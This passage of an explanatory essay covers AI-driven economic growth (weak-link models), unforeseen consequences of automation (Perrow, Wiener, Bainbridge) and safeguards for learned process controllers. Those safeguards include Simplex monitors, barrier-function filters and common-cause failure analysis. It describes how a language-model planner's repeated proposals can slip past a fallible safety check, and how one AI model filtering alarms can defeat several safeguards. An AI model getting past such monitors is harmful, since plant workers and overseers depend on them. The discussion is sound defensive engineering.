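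The Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) that growth could speed up very slowly even if machines keep improving and take over more and more work. In their model, the tasks that people continue to do, which they call weak links, hold back everything else.

### The weak-link calculation

In the model, producing anything takes many tasks. Task i has a weight αi and an output yi, and the weights add up to 1. Total output Y satisfies

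Y^((σ−1)/σ) = Σ αi · yi^((σ−1)/σ).

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, the economy needs the tasks in fixed proportions, as a car needs four wheels. If σ is above 1, enough of one task can replace another altogether. With σ at 0.5 the exponent is −1 and the formula becomes simple:

1/Y = Σ αi / yi.

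Suppose every task starts with an output of 1, so Y is also 1. Machines then make output unlimited for half the tasks, by weight, while the rest stay the same. The terms for the unlimited tasks shrink to zero, leaving 1/Y = 0.5, so total output doubles. If 95 percent of the tasks become unlimited, 1/Y = 0.05 and total output rises twentyfold. Both figures are upper limits, since no real machine has unlimited output.

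The twentyfold gain is much smaller if we use Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, with which the same changes multiply output by only 1.3 and 3.6. Work that people could do from a computer makes up about a third of the economy by value, and at that elasticity, unlimited automation of all of it raises output by less than a fifth.

Computers provide some evidence that the elasticity is low. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of US business income going to computing equipment fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If abundant computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have grown. Published estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole range from about 0.3 to 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity for individual tasks must be lower.

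They then simulate two futures. In the first, machines throughout the economy improve at the average rate for US business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is just 13 percent above its old trend. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but growth would have become extraordinary well before then. Princeton's summary of their February talk (2026) gave a single delay of 75 years before explosive growth, which hides how much the delay depends on the assumed rate of improvement.

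The speed of past automation is the least reliable input to Jones and Tonetti's estimates. They asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge what share of them machines did in each decade, and in an earlier draft they called this the key "weak link" in their results. Their main estimate is that machines improve at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. If the true rate of automation is half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

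*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply on the blog Bayesian Investor, adds that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI that can learn many kinds of task. It also attributes the slow growth in their simulations almost entirely to the low elasticity. This overstates the elasticity's role, because both simulations use an elasticity of 0.3 and only one shows slow growth. The reply's main point, that the elasticity stops mattering once no weak link is human labour, is sounder. Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode when machines take over the last weak-link tasks done by people, so the dispute is about when that happens.

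The weak link could also be land or energy rather than labour. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, doubt that natural resources will impose a hard limit soon. Resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers to the ground. In their model, a resource share of 5 percent slows an automated economy but still lets it grow more than ten times as fast as before. This assumes that other inputs can partly replace land and ore. If they cannot, even a small resource share could eventually stop growth.

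### What happens to the workers who are no longer needed

Binder also considers an economy in which one task in 20 still needs people. He says production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. He expects that someone will probably have automated that task too by then.

The twentyfold figure matches the one above only by coincidence. In the weak-link calculation with an elasticity of 0.5, workers don't change tasks, and output rises because abundant tasks partly make up for scarce ones. Binder allows no such substitution, so each unit of output needs as much of the last task as before. Output rises because twenty times as many people do that task.

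The table combines the two ideas using Jones and Tonetti's formulas. It gives the highest possible output as a multiple of the starting level, assuming that people do every task at first and are equally good at all of them.

| Elasticity | Half free, nobody moves | 95% free, nobody moves | Half free, everyone moves | 95% free, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
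| 0.3 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 400 |

Moving the workers multiplies the gain by two when half the tasks are free and by twenty when 95 percent are, whatever the elasticity. Anyone who quotes the small numbers on the left as a limit on growth therefore assumes that people whose jobs disappear do nothing useful afterwards. Jones and Tonetti let workers move in their full simulations, but growth is still slow because machines take over tasks gradually and produce a limited amount when they do.

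Binder's figure depends on everyone being able to do the last task. Suppose the example plant and its suppliers employ 100 people, and five of them inspect and certify pressure vessels. Output could rise twentyfold if all 100 could do that work, but only threefold if just ten of the other 95 could qualify, bringing the total to 15. Training takes years for some jobs, and the people who lose work may live far from the plants that need them, though higher pay for the scarce work would encourage them to switch. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues that such bottlenecks could make automation good for workers, provided the machines vastly outperform them.

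Workers can shift most easily between tasks within a single job. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay from the US think tank EIG, gives the example of a radiologist who spends the time once taken by routine triage on difficult diagnoses. Plant operators who stop adjusting setpoints by hand could likewise spend more time looking for developing faults. Retraining an accountant as a pipefitter is much harder, and Binder's twentyfold rise would require a great many such career changes.

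### What current figures show

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 measures that should rise if AI were starting to cause explosive growth. The lab rates two of them as strong evidence, three as mild evidence and seven as neutral, and finds "no decisive evidence of takeoff at present". Growth in output, productivity and total energy use looks ordinary. Electricity generation is growing slightly faster than usual, which the lab rates as mild evidence.

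The two strong ratings are less impressive than they sound, because a measure can get one by continuing to rise at its old pace. The measures are the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and software and research as a share of business assets, and both have been rising for a long time. The lab fits a trend to each measure up to 2019 but compares recent values with the trend's level in 2010. It chose this method deliberately, because it counts a lasting trend as evidence.

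The lab's "network-adjusted capital share" is the measure closest to the idea of robots that build robots. It is the share of each dollar spent on a product that ends up paying for capital rather than labour, counted through the whole chain of suppliers. At 100 percent, machines would make the product and all its parts and materials with no human work. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century.

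These results are evidence against the view that explosive growth has already begun, but they do little to settle what comes next, since Binder expects nothing unusual until AI can do nearly all human work. Jones and Tonetti ran their slow simulation with three endings, in which machines eventually do every task, never quite do every task, or leave 3 percent of tasks to people forever. Growth explodes in one case and almost stops in another, but the three paths look the same for the first 75 years, so even decades of growth data might not show which path the economy is on.

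### What would count against the slow view

Brooks's claim about hands is partly testable. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he says that the dexterity of robots in use will stay "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he keeps his older forecast that dexterous robot hands will not be generally available before 2030, and hopes for them by 2040. "Pathetic" is hard to measure, but his colleague Benjie Holson has proposed fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Brooks would be wrong if robots on general sale could do most of these tasks reliably by the early 2030s. Even if he is right about hands, he could be wrong about how much they matter if robots with simple grippers took over most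 maintenance in plants built for people.

The main measure of adoption to watch is the share of large plants where AI control actually runs the process. Brooks's rule of 20 years or more implies that most large plants will still lack it in the mid-2030s. If most had it by then, that would be strong evidence against the rule, especially if many of those plants were old.

The weak-link argument would seem less convincing if computing's share of income grew while its price kept falling, or if people who lost office work moved quickly into the physical jobs that machines could not do. Several years of growth above 4 percent in the United States, other than in a recovery from recession, would be hard to reconcile with the slow simulation. Growth figures would probably be the last of these signs to appear, because a few hundred plants could change completely before national statistics showed it.

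## The view that the important consequences cannot be foreseen

People who forecast fast growth and people who forecast slow growth both assume that somebody has picked the right things to measure. A third group doubts this. They accept that an engineer can predict next month's steam use, but they don't think anyone can predict the accidents, changes of habit and chain reactions that will matter most. Their arguments come from sociology, mathematics, psychology and the study of accidents, and most are decades older than learned controllers. People often quote these arguments together, although some concern what nobody can know and others concern what people find out too late.

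### Merton's five sources

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton asked why deliberate actions have results that nobody expected. He named five causes, each of which could affect the example plant.

The most obvious source of unforeseen consequences is ignorance. The plant's engineers may not know how an ageing catalyst behaves in a cooler reactor, because nobody has run one that way for long. They could run tests to find out, but these might take months, and Merton recognised that people often have to act before they can learn more. Another source is error, especially the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. An engineer who has installed three learned controllers without trouble may skip a test on the fourth.

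Merton called his third source the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want one result so much that they ignore the others. An owner with a huge gas bill may watch the steam meter and never check the neighbours' steam pressure. Basic values can have a similar effect. A company that believes on principle that people are less reliable than machines may forbid operators to override the controller and not consider how the ban affects their skills. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it describes, as when operators hear that the controller will replace them and quit before it does.

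*The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected* (Mica, 2015) lists complexity separately from ignorance. The distinction is useful for a plant because more testing can show how a catalyst ages, but it may not help much if the problem comes from many parts that affect each other.

Merton's list only partly supports the idea that consequences are unforeseeable. An owner who ignores the neighbours' steam pressure, for example, could have asked about it. Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences, while many later writers prefer "unintended", and an unintended effect may be easy to foresee. Nobody wants unreacted feed to build up in a cool reactor, for instance, but any specialist in chemical hazards would warn of it.

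A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, similarly disputes the idea that new technology always brings unknown dangers. Much of the harm comes from flows of material and energy that scientists already understand, since "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". This is a good reply when the hazard is a known chemical in a known quantity. It is weaker for the learned controller, because engineers can know that feed can build up without knowing whether the controller will let it. The article describes two other kinds of risk as hard to manage, and AI in industry brings both: risks that depend on how people respond to a technology, and risks from technologies with broad, poorly defined abilities.

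It is also hard to judge afterwards what people could have foreseen. The sociologist Charles Perrow gives an example in his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*. US safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. They then returned, called the plant an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. Perrow adds that investigators who find two faulty conditions at an accident site rarely check how many other plants have the same conditions and no accident.

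### Wiener's argument about speed

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, conceded in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people might eventually understand any machine they build. But he warned that this understanding may come long after the machine has finished its task, when criticism is useless. He pointed to draughts programs that learned to beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

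A stop button doesn't solve this problem, because the person in charge also has to know when to press it. Wiener compared the situation to ataxia, a nervous disease in which the patient's muscles work but send back no information about the body's position, so the patient falls over.

The argument comes down to a comparison of times. People can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time for the action to work < time until the harm.

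Suppose the example plant's operator needs one minute to notice a fault and four to decide what to do, and the cooling takes two minutes to work. If the reactor overheats dangerously five minutes after the first sign, the operator will be two minutes too late. A reliable warning five minutes earlier, like those reported for Honeywell's assistant, would leave three minutes to spare.

The machine doesn't have to be especially fast to do harm. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that nobody is buying the bottles. He also thought trouble could arise whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. For example, the reactor's controller might change its steam demand every few seconds while the boiler house takes twenty minutes to respond.

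Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the best-known draughts program, answered Wiener in *Science* the same year. He wrote that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel* gives a longer version of the quotation, which makes an exception for occasional malfunctions. Samuel's reply is about where a machine's goals come from. It could be true and still not help the owner of the bottle factory, whose machines did exactly what he had told them to do. The exception for malfunctions also matters a great deal in a chemical plant.

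Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* concludes that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. That is fair for some of them, such as mass unemployment, but his argument about speed is conditional and gives no dates. Its main weakness is that it applies only to human supervisors. An automatic shutdown can act in a second without understanding anything, if somebody chose the right reading for it to monitor.

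### Normal accidents

Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four things failed, by Perrow's count. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of these failures. Together, the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

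Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999) attributes such events to two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. Tight coupling lets a disturbance in one part reach another before anyone can step in. Tightly coupled processes can't wait, their steps have to happen in a fixed order, and they have little slack. When a system has both properties, Perrow considers accidents inevitable, and he calls them "normal" for that reason, not because they are frequent.

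One of his cases shows how parts with no planned connection can interact. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* scraped a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, and the wreck cut into an oil tank exactly where the tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat and leaked around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Later, firefighters opened a door and met a series of explosions from three nearly empty gas bottles stored behind it. They retreated because they thought oil vapour was exploding.

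Chemical plants rank near nuclear plants in Perrow's scheme because they use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can spread to earlier stages as well as later ones. A failure halfway along an assembly line usually just stops the line. Designers often accept complex interactions and tight coupling because they make a plant more efficient. A learned controller scored on energy savings might therefore push the example plant further towards both, by using up the spare steam and time that once absorbed small faults.

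The usual response is to add safeguards, but these add parts that can fail. According to Princeton University Press's summary of *Normal Accidents*, a test of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl disaster. Perrow also sees a conflict over who should decide, because tight coupling requires quick decisions from the centre, while strange interactions require people on the spot who can work out what is happening. An AI agent with access to every sensor might do both jobs, but it would also link previously unconnected units.

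### Objections to normal accident theory

Critics say that Perrow's categories are hard to test, and the theory's history supports this criticism. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000) said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Challenger space shuttle and the Exxon Valdez bore out his warnings "perfectly". Perrow says that none of the four was a true system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. If a sympathetic reviewer and the theory's author disagree about its most famous examples, other people will struggle to decide which accidents count. Perrow replies that Wolf and Berniker found a workable way to measure complexity and coupling in chemical plants in 1999, and that their results support him. This is the right kind of evidence, but it comes from a single study.

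The other main objection comes from research on high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do complex and dangerous work with few accidents. The researchers credit constant training, learning from experience and a concern for safety at every level. The political scientist Scott Sagan later compared their explanation with Perrow's, using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, and found Perrow's more convincing. *Social Control of Technological Risks* favours the high-reliability explanation, with civil aviation and nuclear power as its main examples. It puts the eventual death toll from Chernobyl at about 4,000, compared with about 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010 alone from air pollution from coal-fired power stations.

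Part of this dispute is about scale, and both sides could be describing the same industry correctly. Suppose a plant has a system accident once in 10,000 years on average. Over 40 years, it has a 99.6 percent chance of having no such accident, and its managers will probably credit their training. Among 1,000 such plants, all independent, the chance of at least one accident in those 40 years is 98 percent.

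The successes of aviation and nuclear power may also be hard to repeat. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes them partly to the small number of nuclear sites, highly standardised aircraft designs, and technically competent operators who share what they learn. Learned controllers will run in thousands of dissimilar plants, and their software may change before anyone has much experience with it.

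Perrow has conceded that failures may not spread as far as people expect. Many computers failed when their clocks reached the year 2000, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that could have been as deadly as Bhopal. None killed as many people, because a catastrophe also requires the wrong wind or a spark, and people nearby who have had no warning.

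### Counting the combinations

A plant seems to have too many possible interactions for anyone to check them all. Fifty devices form 1,225 pairs (50 × 49 / 2) and 19,600 groups of three (50 × 49 × 48 / 6). At ten minutes each, an engineer working full time would need about five weeks to check the pairs, more than a year and a half to check the groups of three, and about 19 years to check the groups of four.

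Most pairs of devices have no effect on each other, so this greatly overstates the work. Perrow himself says that most interactions in every system are planned and visible, and that complex ones are few even in complex systems. If each of the 50 devices connects directly to four others, there are 100 connected pairs and at most 300 connected triples, which one engineer could check in under two weeks.

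But a wiring diagram leaves some connections out. No drawing of the tanker would have shown oil flowing from the cargo to the engine room. Heat, vibration, a shared power supply or a shared software update can link devices that the diagram shows as separate. The engineer therefore has to check somewhere between 300 and 19,600 triples, and nobody knows exactly how many.

Another argument about combinations is easier to defend. Suppose each device is faulty 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. Any particular three devices are all faulty at once for about half a minute a year, but on average at least three of the 50 are faulty at once for about five days a year. The plant's owner can therefore be fairly sure that triple faults will occur, even without knowing which devices they will involve. Most will be harmless. Shared software or power would make simultaneous faults more common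 than this calculation suggests.

### How errors grow, and how control shrinks them

The other mathematical argument comes from the study of chaotic systems such as the weather, where tiny differences grow until they dominate. If an error starts at size e and doubles every hour, it reaches a size E that makes the forecast useless after

T = log₂(E/e) hours.

Measuring a thousand times more accurately divides e by 1,000, and since log₂(1,000) is about 10, this extends the forecast by only about ten hours. A millionfold improvement would add about twenty hours. If this argument is right, better sensors will never allow detailed forecasts far ahead.

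A chemical plant differs from the weather because engineers build control loops to stop deviations from growing. Let x be the gap between the reactor's temperature and its setpoint. Without control, the gap grows by a factor a each minute, and a is about 1.012 if it doubles hourly. A controller that reads the gap and removes k times its size changes the rule to

next x = (a − k) × x.

With k = 0.1, the factor is about 0.91. A gap of 5 degrees shrinks to 0.1 degrees in about 42 minutes, and the accuracy of the first measurement hardly matters. Even if new disturbances add as much as 0.1 degrees every minute, the gap eventually stays within about 1.1 degrees. An engineer could forecast that the temperature will be within this range a year from now as confidently as an hour from now, as long as the loop keeps working and the disturbances stay small.

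Errors grow again when the control is badly designed. With k = 2.2, each correction overshoots so far that the temperature swings back and forth, and the gap doubles about every four minutes, much faster than with no control. Delay makes this mistake easier to make. If the controller's reading is one minute old, the largest safe value of k falls from about 2 to 1.

Loops that are stable separately can also be unstable together. Suppose the reactor and the boiler house each remove 10 percent of their own deviation every minute, and each passes on a disturbance equal to 15 percent of its deviation to the other. If both deviate in the same direction, their combined deviation grows by 5 percent a minute and doubles about every 14 minutes. Engineers who tested either unit alone would see it settle. This is a better example of the worry about tight coupling than the weather is, and engineers who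 know the strength of the connection can calculate the result in advance.

Control has no direct effect on things that nobody measures, so the temperature may stay close to its setpoint while unreacted feed builds up. A small error can also have a large effect near a threshold, because a reading just above the safety limit shuts off the feed and one just below does not. A loop can correct only as much as its equipment allows. Once the cooling valve is fully open, k is effectively zero for any further heating, and the gap can start growing again.

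### Operators who have lost their practice

When automatic equipment reaches its limit, a person usually has to take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes this person both more important and less prepared. She observed that designers who distrust operators still leave them the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest.

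An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-judged actions. An inexperienced one overcorrects and makes it swing around the target, as a controller with too high a gain does. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may now be inexperienced. Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that those who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

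Watching the automation is no easier. According to the studies she cites, people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. Suppose deposits slowly block a reactor's cooling jacket. The controller opens the coolant valve a little further each day, from 40 percent in March to 95 percent in May, and the temperature reading stays normal. An ordinary PID loop would do the same, but engineers can put an alarm on its valve position. A learned controller might spread the correction over the coolant, the feed rate and the temperature, so that no single reading looks wrong.

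The loss of skill can be foreseen, since Bainbridge described it over 40 years ago and suggested remedies. Operators could run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. It is much harder to foresee which faults they will have to deal with. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her criticism to training and written procedures, which can also add to the problems they are meant to solve.

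### The Collingridge dilemma

Skills that disappear over several years also make it harder for a company to reverse its decision. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once they do know, "control has become costly and slow", a line from the book quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause.

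During a trial, the owner of the example plant could disconnect the learned controller in an afternoon. Five years later, the company may have stopped training operators to run the reactor by hand and sold the boiler that the steam savings made unnecessary. If a flaw then comes to light, replacing the boiler and training operators again could take years, even though the software could still be removed in an afternoon. Reversing the change across a whole industry would be harder still, because suppliers, insurers and training colleges would have adapted too.

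People can control some technologies' harms, although the dilemma, taken literally, implies that they never can. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that countries put millions of dirty cars on the road and then cleaned them up. Regulation came late but worked, helped by decades of better engineering. The article adds that late control succeeds only if the damage doesn't become sudden or irreversible in the meantime, as it does when a reactor explodes. Car pollution met this condition because smog clears when emissions fall.

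Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless either. Genus and Stirling list the remedies he proposed, including keeping several options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones that depend on expensive, specialised infrastructure. For the example plant, this could mean keeping the old controller connected and the spare boiler in working order, and having operators run the reactor by hand for part of each week. The company would give up some of its steam savings, but it could return to its old way of working within a day, whatever the flaw turned out to be.

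## The view that a system can be kept safe without predicting it

Keeping the old controller connected helps with almost any flaw in the new one, including flaws nobody has thought of. Many control and safety engineers design whole plants on this principle. They argue that people don't need to predict a controller's behavior if they can limit which actions it can take.

The simplest limits are physical. Suppose the example reactor's feed pump, even at full speed, delivers no more than the cooling can handle. Then no software can overheat the reactor by feeding it too fast, as long as the feed reacts as it arrives.

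Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, explains the reasoning in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*. AI developers mostly try to make a model trustworthy, while process safety engineers assume that every operator, sensor and program will be wrong at some point and design the plant to stay safe when that happens. The danger therefore depends mainly on what an AI system is allowed to change. Koelemij would let AI optimise and advise, but never alter shutdown logic, change the limits that trigger a shutdown or bypass a safeguard. He argues from principle and gives no failure figures. But the principle is much older than AI, and the engineers at Fadhili followed it when they left the plant's safety functions unchanged.

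This approach still needs predictions, but smaller ones, such as how fast the reactor can heat up or how often a valve sticks. Engineers can measure both, but they can't measure everything a learned controller might try.

### Layers of protection

Engineers estimate the value of safeguards by multiplying. Suppose the example reactor has a dangerous upset once in ten years. An alarm sounds, and the operator fails to deal with the problem one time in ten. The automatic shutdown then fails one time in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, the accident rate is

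0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year,

or one accident in 10,000 years. These figures are invented, but the calculation is the usual one. It needs no theory of why the upset happened, so it works equally well for a learned controller, a tired operator or a broken pump.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Suppose a single fault defeats both layers in 5 percent of upsets, and the layers fail independently in the other 95 percent. The rate becomes

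0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0051 per year,

or about one accident in 200 years. Over a 40-year life, the chance of an accident rises from 0.4 percent to about 18 percent. Engineers call this kind of shared fault a common-cause failure, and better safeguards do little about it, as the table shows.

| Share of upsets in which one fault defeats both layers | Shutdown fails | One accident in about |
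|---|---|---|
| None | 1 time in 100 | 10,000 years |
| 5% | 1 time in 100 | 200 years |
| 5% | 1 time in 1,000 | 200 years |
| 0.5% | 1 time in 100 | 1,700 years |
| 0.1% | 1 time in 100 | 5,000 years |

Making the shutdown ten times as reliable adds only about three years to the average time between accidents, while making the shared fault ten times rarer adds nearly 1,500. An owner with money for one improvement should therefore look for things the layers share, such as a sensor or a power supply.

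A single AI model can make several safeguards fail together. Suppose the owner buys one model to tune the process, filter alarms and advise the operator, and then a new supplier delivers feed that reacts more slowly than that in the training data. The model now underestimates the unreacted feed, so it cools the reactor to save steam, and unreacted feed builds up. An alarm goes off because the reactor is releasing too little heat for the feed going in, but the model filters it out as false because its own estimate looks normal. When the operator asks the model for advice, the answer is based on the same estimate.

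Later, something warms the reactor, and the feed begins to react all at once. The shutdown has its own sensor and wiring, and it closes the feed valve as designed when the temperature passes the limit. But the reactor already holds enough unreacted feed for a runaway reaction, so closing the valve doesn't prevent one. The model created these conditions without touching the shutdown. The engineers who gave the shutdown a failure rate of one in a hundred had assumed that stopping the feed would stop the heating.

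Adding a second copy of the model would not help, because both copies would make the same mistake. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this objection to ordinary redundancy for learned components and recommends backups that use different methods or sensors. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents in critical engineering, reports that software faults shared by every identical copy are the main common-cause concern in nuclear power's digital controls, and that the established defence is to use different designs. In the example, a simple heat calculation by a separate device, with an alarm that the model can't hide, would have given the operator a chance to respond before the feed built up.

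### A simple controller in reserve

A shutdown stops production, so owners would like something less drastic to act first. One option is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe normally runs the process, a simple, thoroughly checked controller is kept in reserve, and a monitor determines when the reserve controller should take over. Engineers originally proposed the architecture for testing new controllers on dangerous equipment and for updating software on running systems.

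In the example plant, the old PID loop could be the reserve. The monitor has to switch to it while it can still keep the reactor below its temperature limit. Suppose the temperature can rise by at most 3 degrees a minute, the monitor checks it once a minute, and extra cooling takes two minutes to work. The temperature could rise 3 degrees before the next check and another 6 before the cooling takes effect, so the monitor must switch 9 degrees below the limit. This margin is the same regardless of why the learned controller let the temperature rise. But if deposits in the cooling jacket double the delay to four minutes, the margin needs to be 15 degrees, and a monitor still set at 9 could let the reactor exceed the limit by 6 degrees.

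A learned controller that saves energy by working close to the limit loses those savings when safety distances are large. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that the high-performance controller can work only where engineers have certified that a reserve controller can recover the system. They give the monitor several reserve controllers and let it select the one that suits the situation. This kept mobile robots safe in path-following tests, even when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

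The monitor also has to handle repeated attempts, because a planner built on a language model may propose one action after another until the monitor accepts one. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a check that wrongly accepts 5 percent of unsafe actions. If every proposal is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that the check accepts at least one of k proposals is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 40 percent for ten proposals and 92 percent for fifty, even though the planner is not trying to evade the check.

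Wan and colleagues address this by having the monitor determine which actions are safe before it receives any proposal. They prove that the safety guarantee then holds for any controller, even a hostile one or one swapped in halfway through a run, provided that the controller has no other route to the equipment and the reserve can keep the plant safe. Under these conditions, the chance of a violation is at most the monitor's risk summed over all decisions, plus the chance that the original safety proof is wrong.

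That sum can be large. A monitor that makes one decision a minute makes 525,600 a year. If the risk is one in a million per decision, the guarantee only limits the chance of a violation within a year to below 53 percent. To bring that limit below one in a thousand, the risk per decision would have to be about two in a billion, which nobody could confirm by trial runs in a real plant.

### Barrier functions

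A barrier function allows smaller corrections than a switch between controllers. Engineers choose a function h of the plant's state x that is positive when the plant is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. The safe region is therefore

h(x) ≥ 0.

For the reactor's temperature, h could be the number of degrees below the limit. The plant stays in the safe region if h never falls too fast. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, express this as

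dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is zero at the edge and grows with distance from it. The plant can move quickly towards the edge from far away, but must slow down as it gets closer and can't cross. The simplest choice is α(h) = s·h, where s is a constant.

A program called a safety filter checks every command against this rule and replaces any command that breaks it with the closest one that doesn't. Suppose the reactor's temperature rises by 4 − 0.1u degrees a minute when the coolant valve is u percent open. The learned controller commands 10 percent, which would heat the reactor by 3 degrees a minute. With s = 0.1 per minute, the filter responds as follows.

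| Degrees below the limit | Fastest rise allowed (degrees a minute) | Valve opening after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 10% (unchanged) |
| 20 | 2 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 35% |
| 0 | 0 | 40% |

The filter works without information about the learned controller's objective. Engineers can adjust how early it intervenes by changing s. For a filter that acts in steps, *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a range from s = 1, which lets the plant use up its whole margin in one step, to values near 0, which make the filter intervene early.

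However, the filter needs a correct model of the reactor. Suppose deposits halve the effect of the coolant, so that the real rise is 4 − 0.05u, and nobody updates the filter. At the limit, the filter still opens the valve to 40 percent, but the temperature keeps rising by 2 degrees a minute. The filter opens the valve further as the temperature rises, until the temperature settles 40 degrees above the limit. Ames and colleagues note that if noise or modelling errors push a system out of the safe region, the filter drives it back. That works for a brief disturbance, but here the error is permanent, and the filter only stops the temperature from rising further. A real reactor would probably do worse, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter. A separate shutdown would have acted well before the temperature got that high, so a filter is no substitute for one.

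Finding a suitable h is difficult too. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, say that these filters usually require accurate equations and hand-designed safety functions. They learn the equations from data instead, which saves work but makes the filter depend on how well the data cover the conditions in which it will operate. Filters can also create new problems. Jäger and colleagues warn of chattering, in which commands jump rapidly back and forth, and *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses cases where the filter makes a system settle in the wrong state or cycle forever. For example, a reactor held at the wrong temperature could satisfy the filter while unreacted feed builds up inside it.

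Despite these problems, filters and reserve controllers have a practical advantage over trying to prove a learned controller safe, because engineers can check a short list of equations or a PID loop much more easily than a neural network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends these safeguards partly because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible.

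### System-theoretic process analysis

All these safeguards protect against hazards that somebody has thought of, so they depend on how people look for hazards. Older methods, such as fault trees, trace accidents back to broken parts. The American engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) because complex, software-heavy systems often have accidents even when every part works as designed. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, and analysts use it to look for commands that would be dangerous in some situations. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps, which an analyst could apply to the example plant as follows.

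**Losses and hazards.** The analyst lists the losses to prevent, such as deaths or a destroyed reactor, and the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses. For example, it is a hazard for a reactor to hold more unreacted feed than its cooling could handle if all the feed reacted at once.

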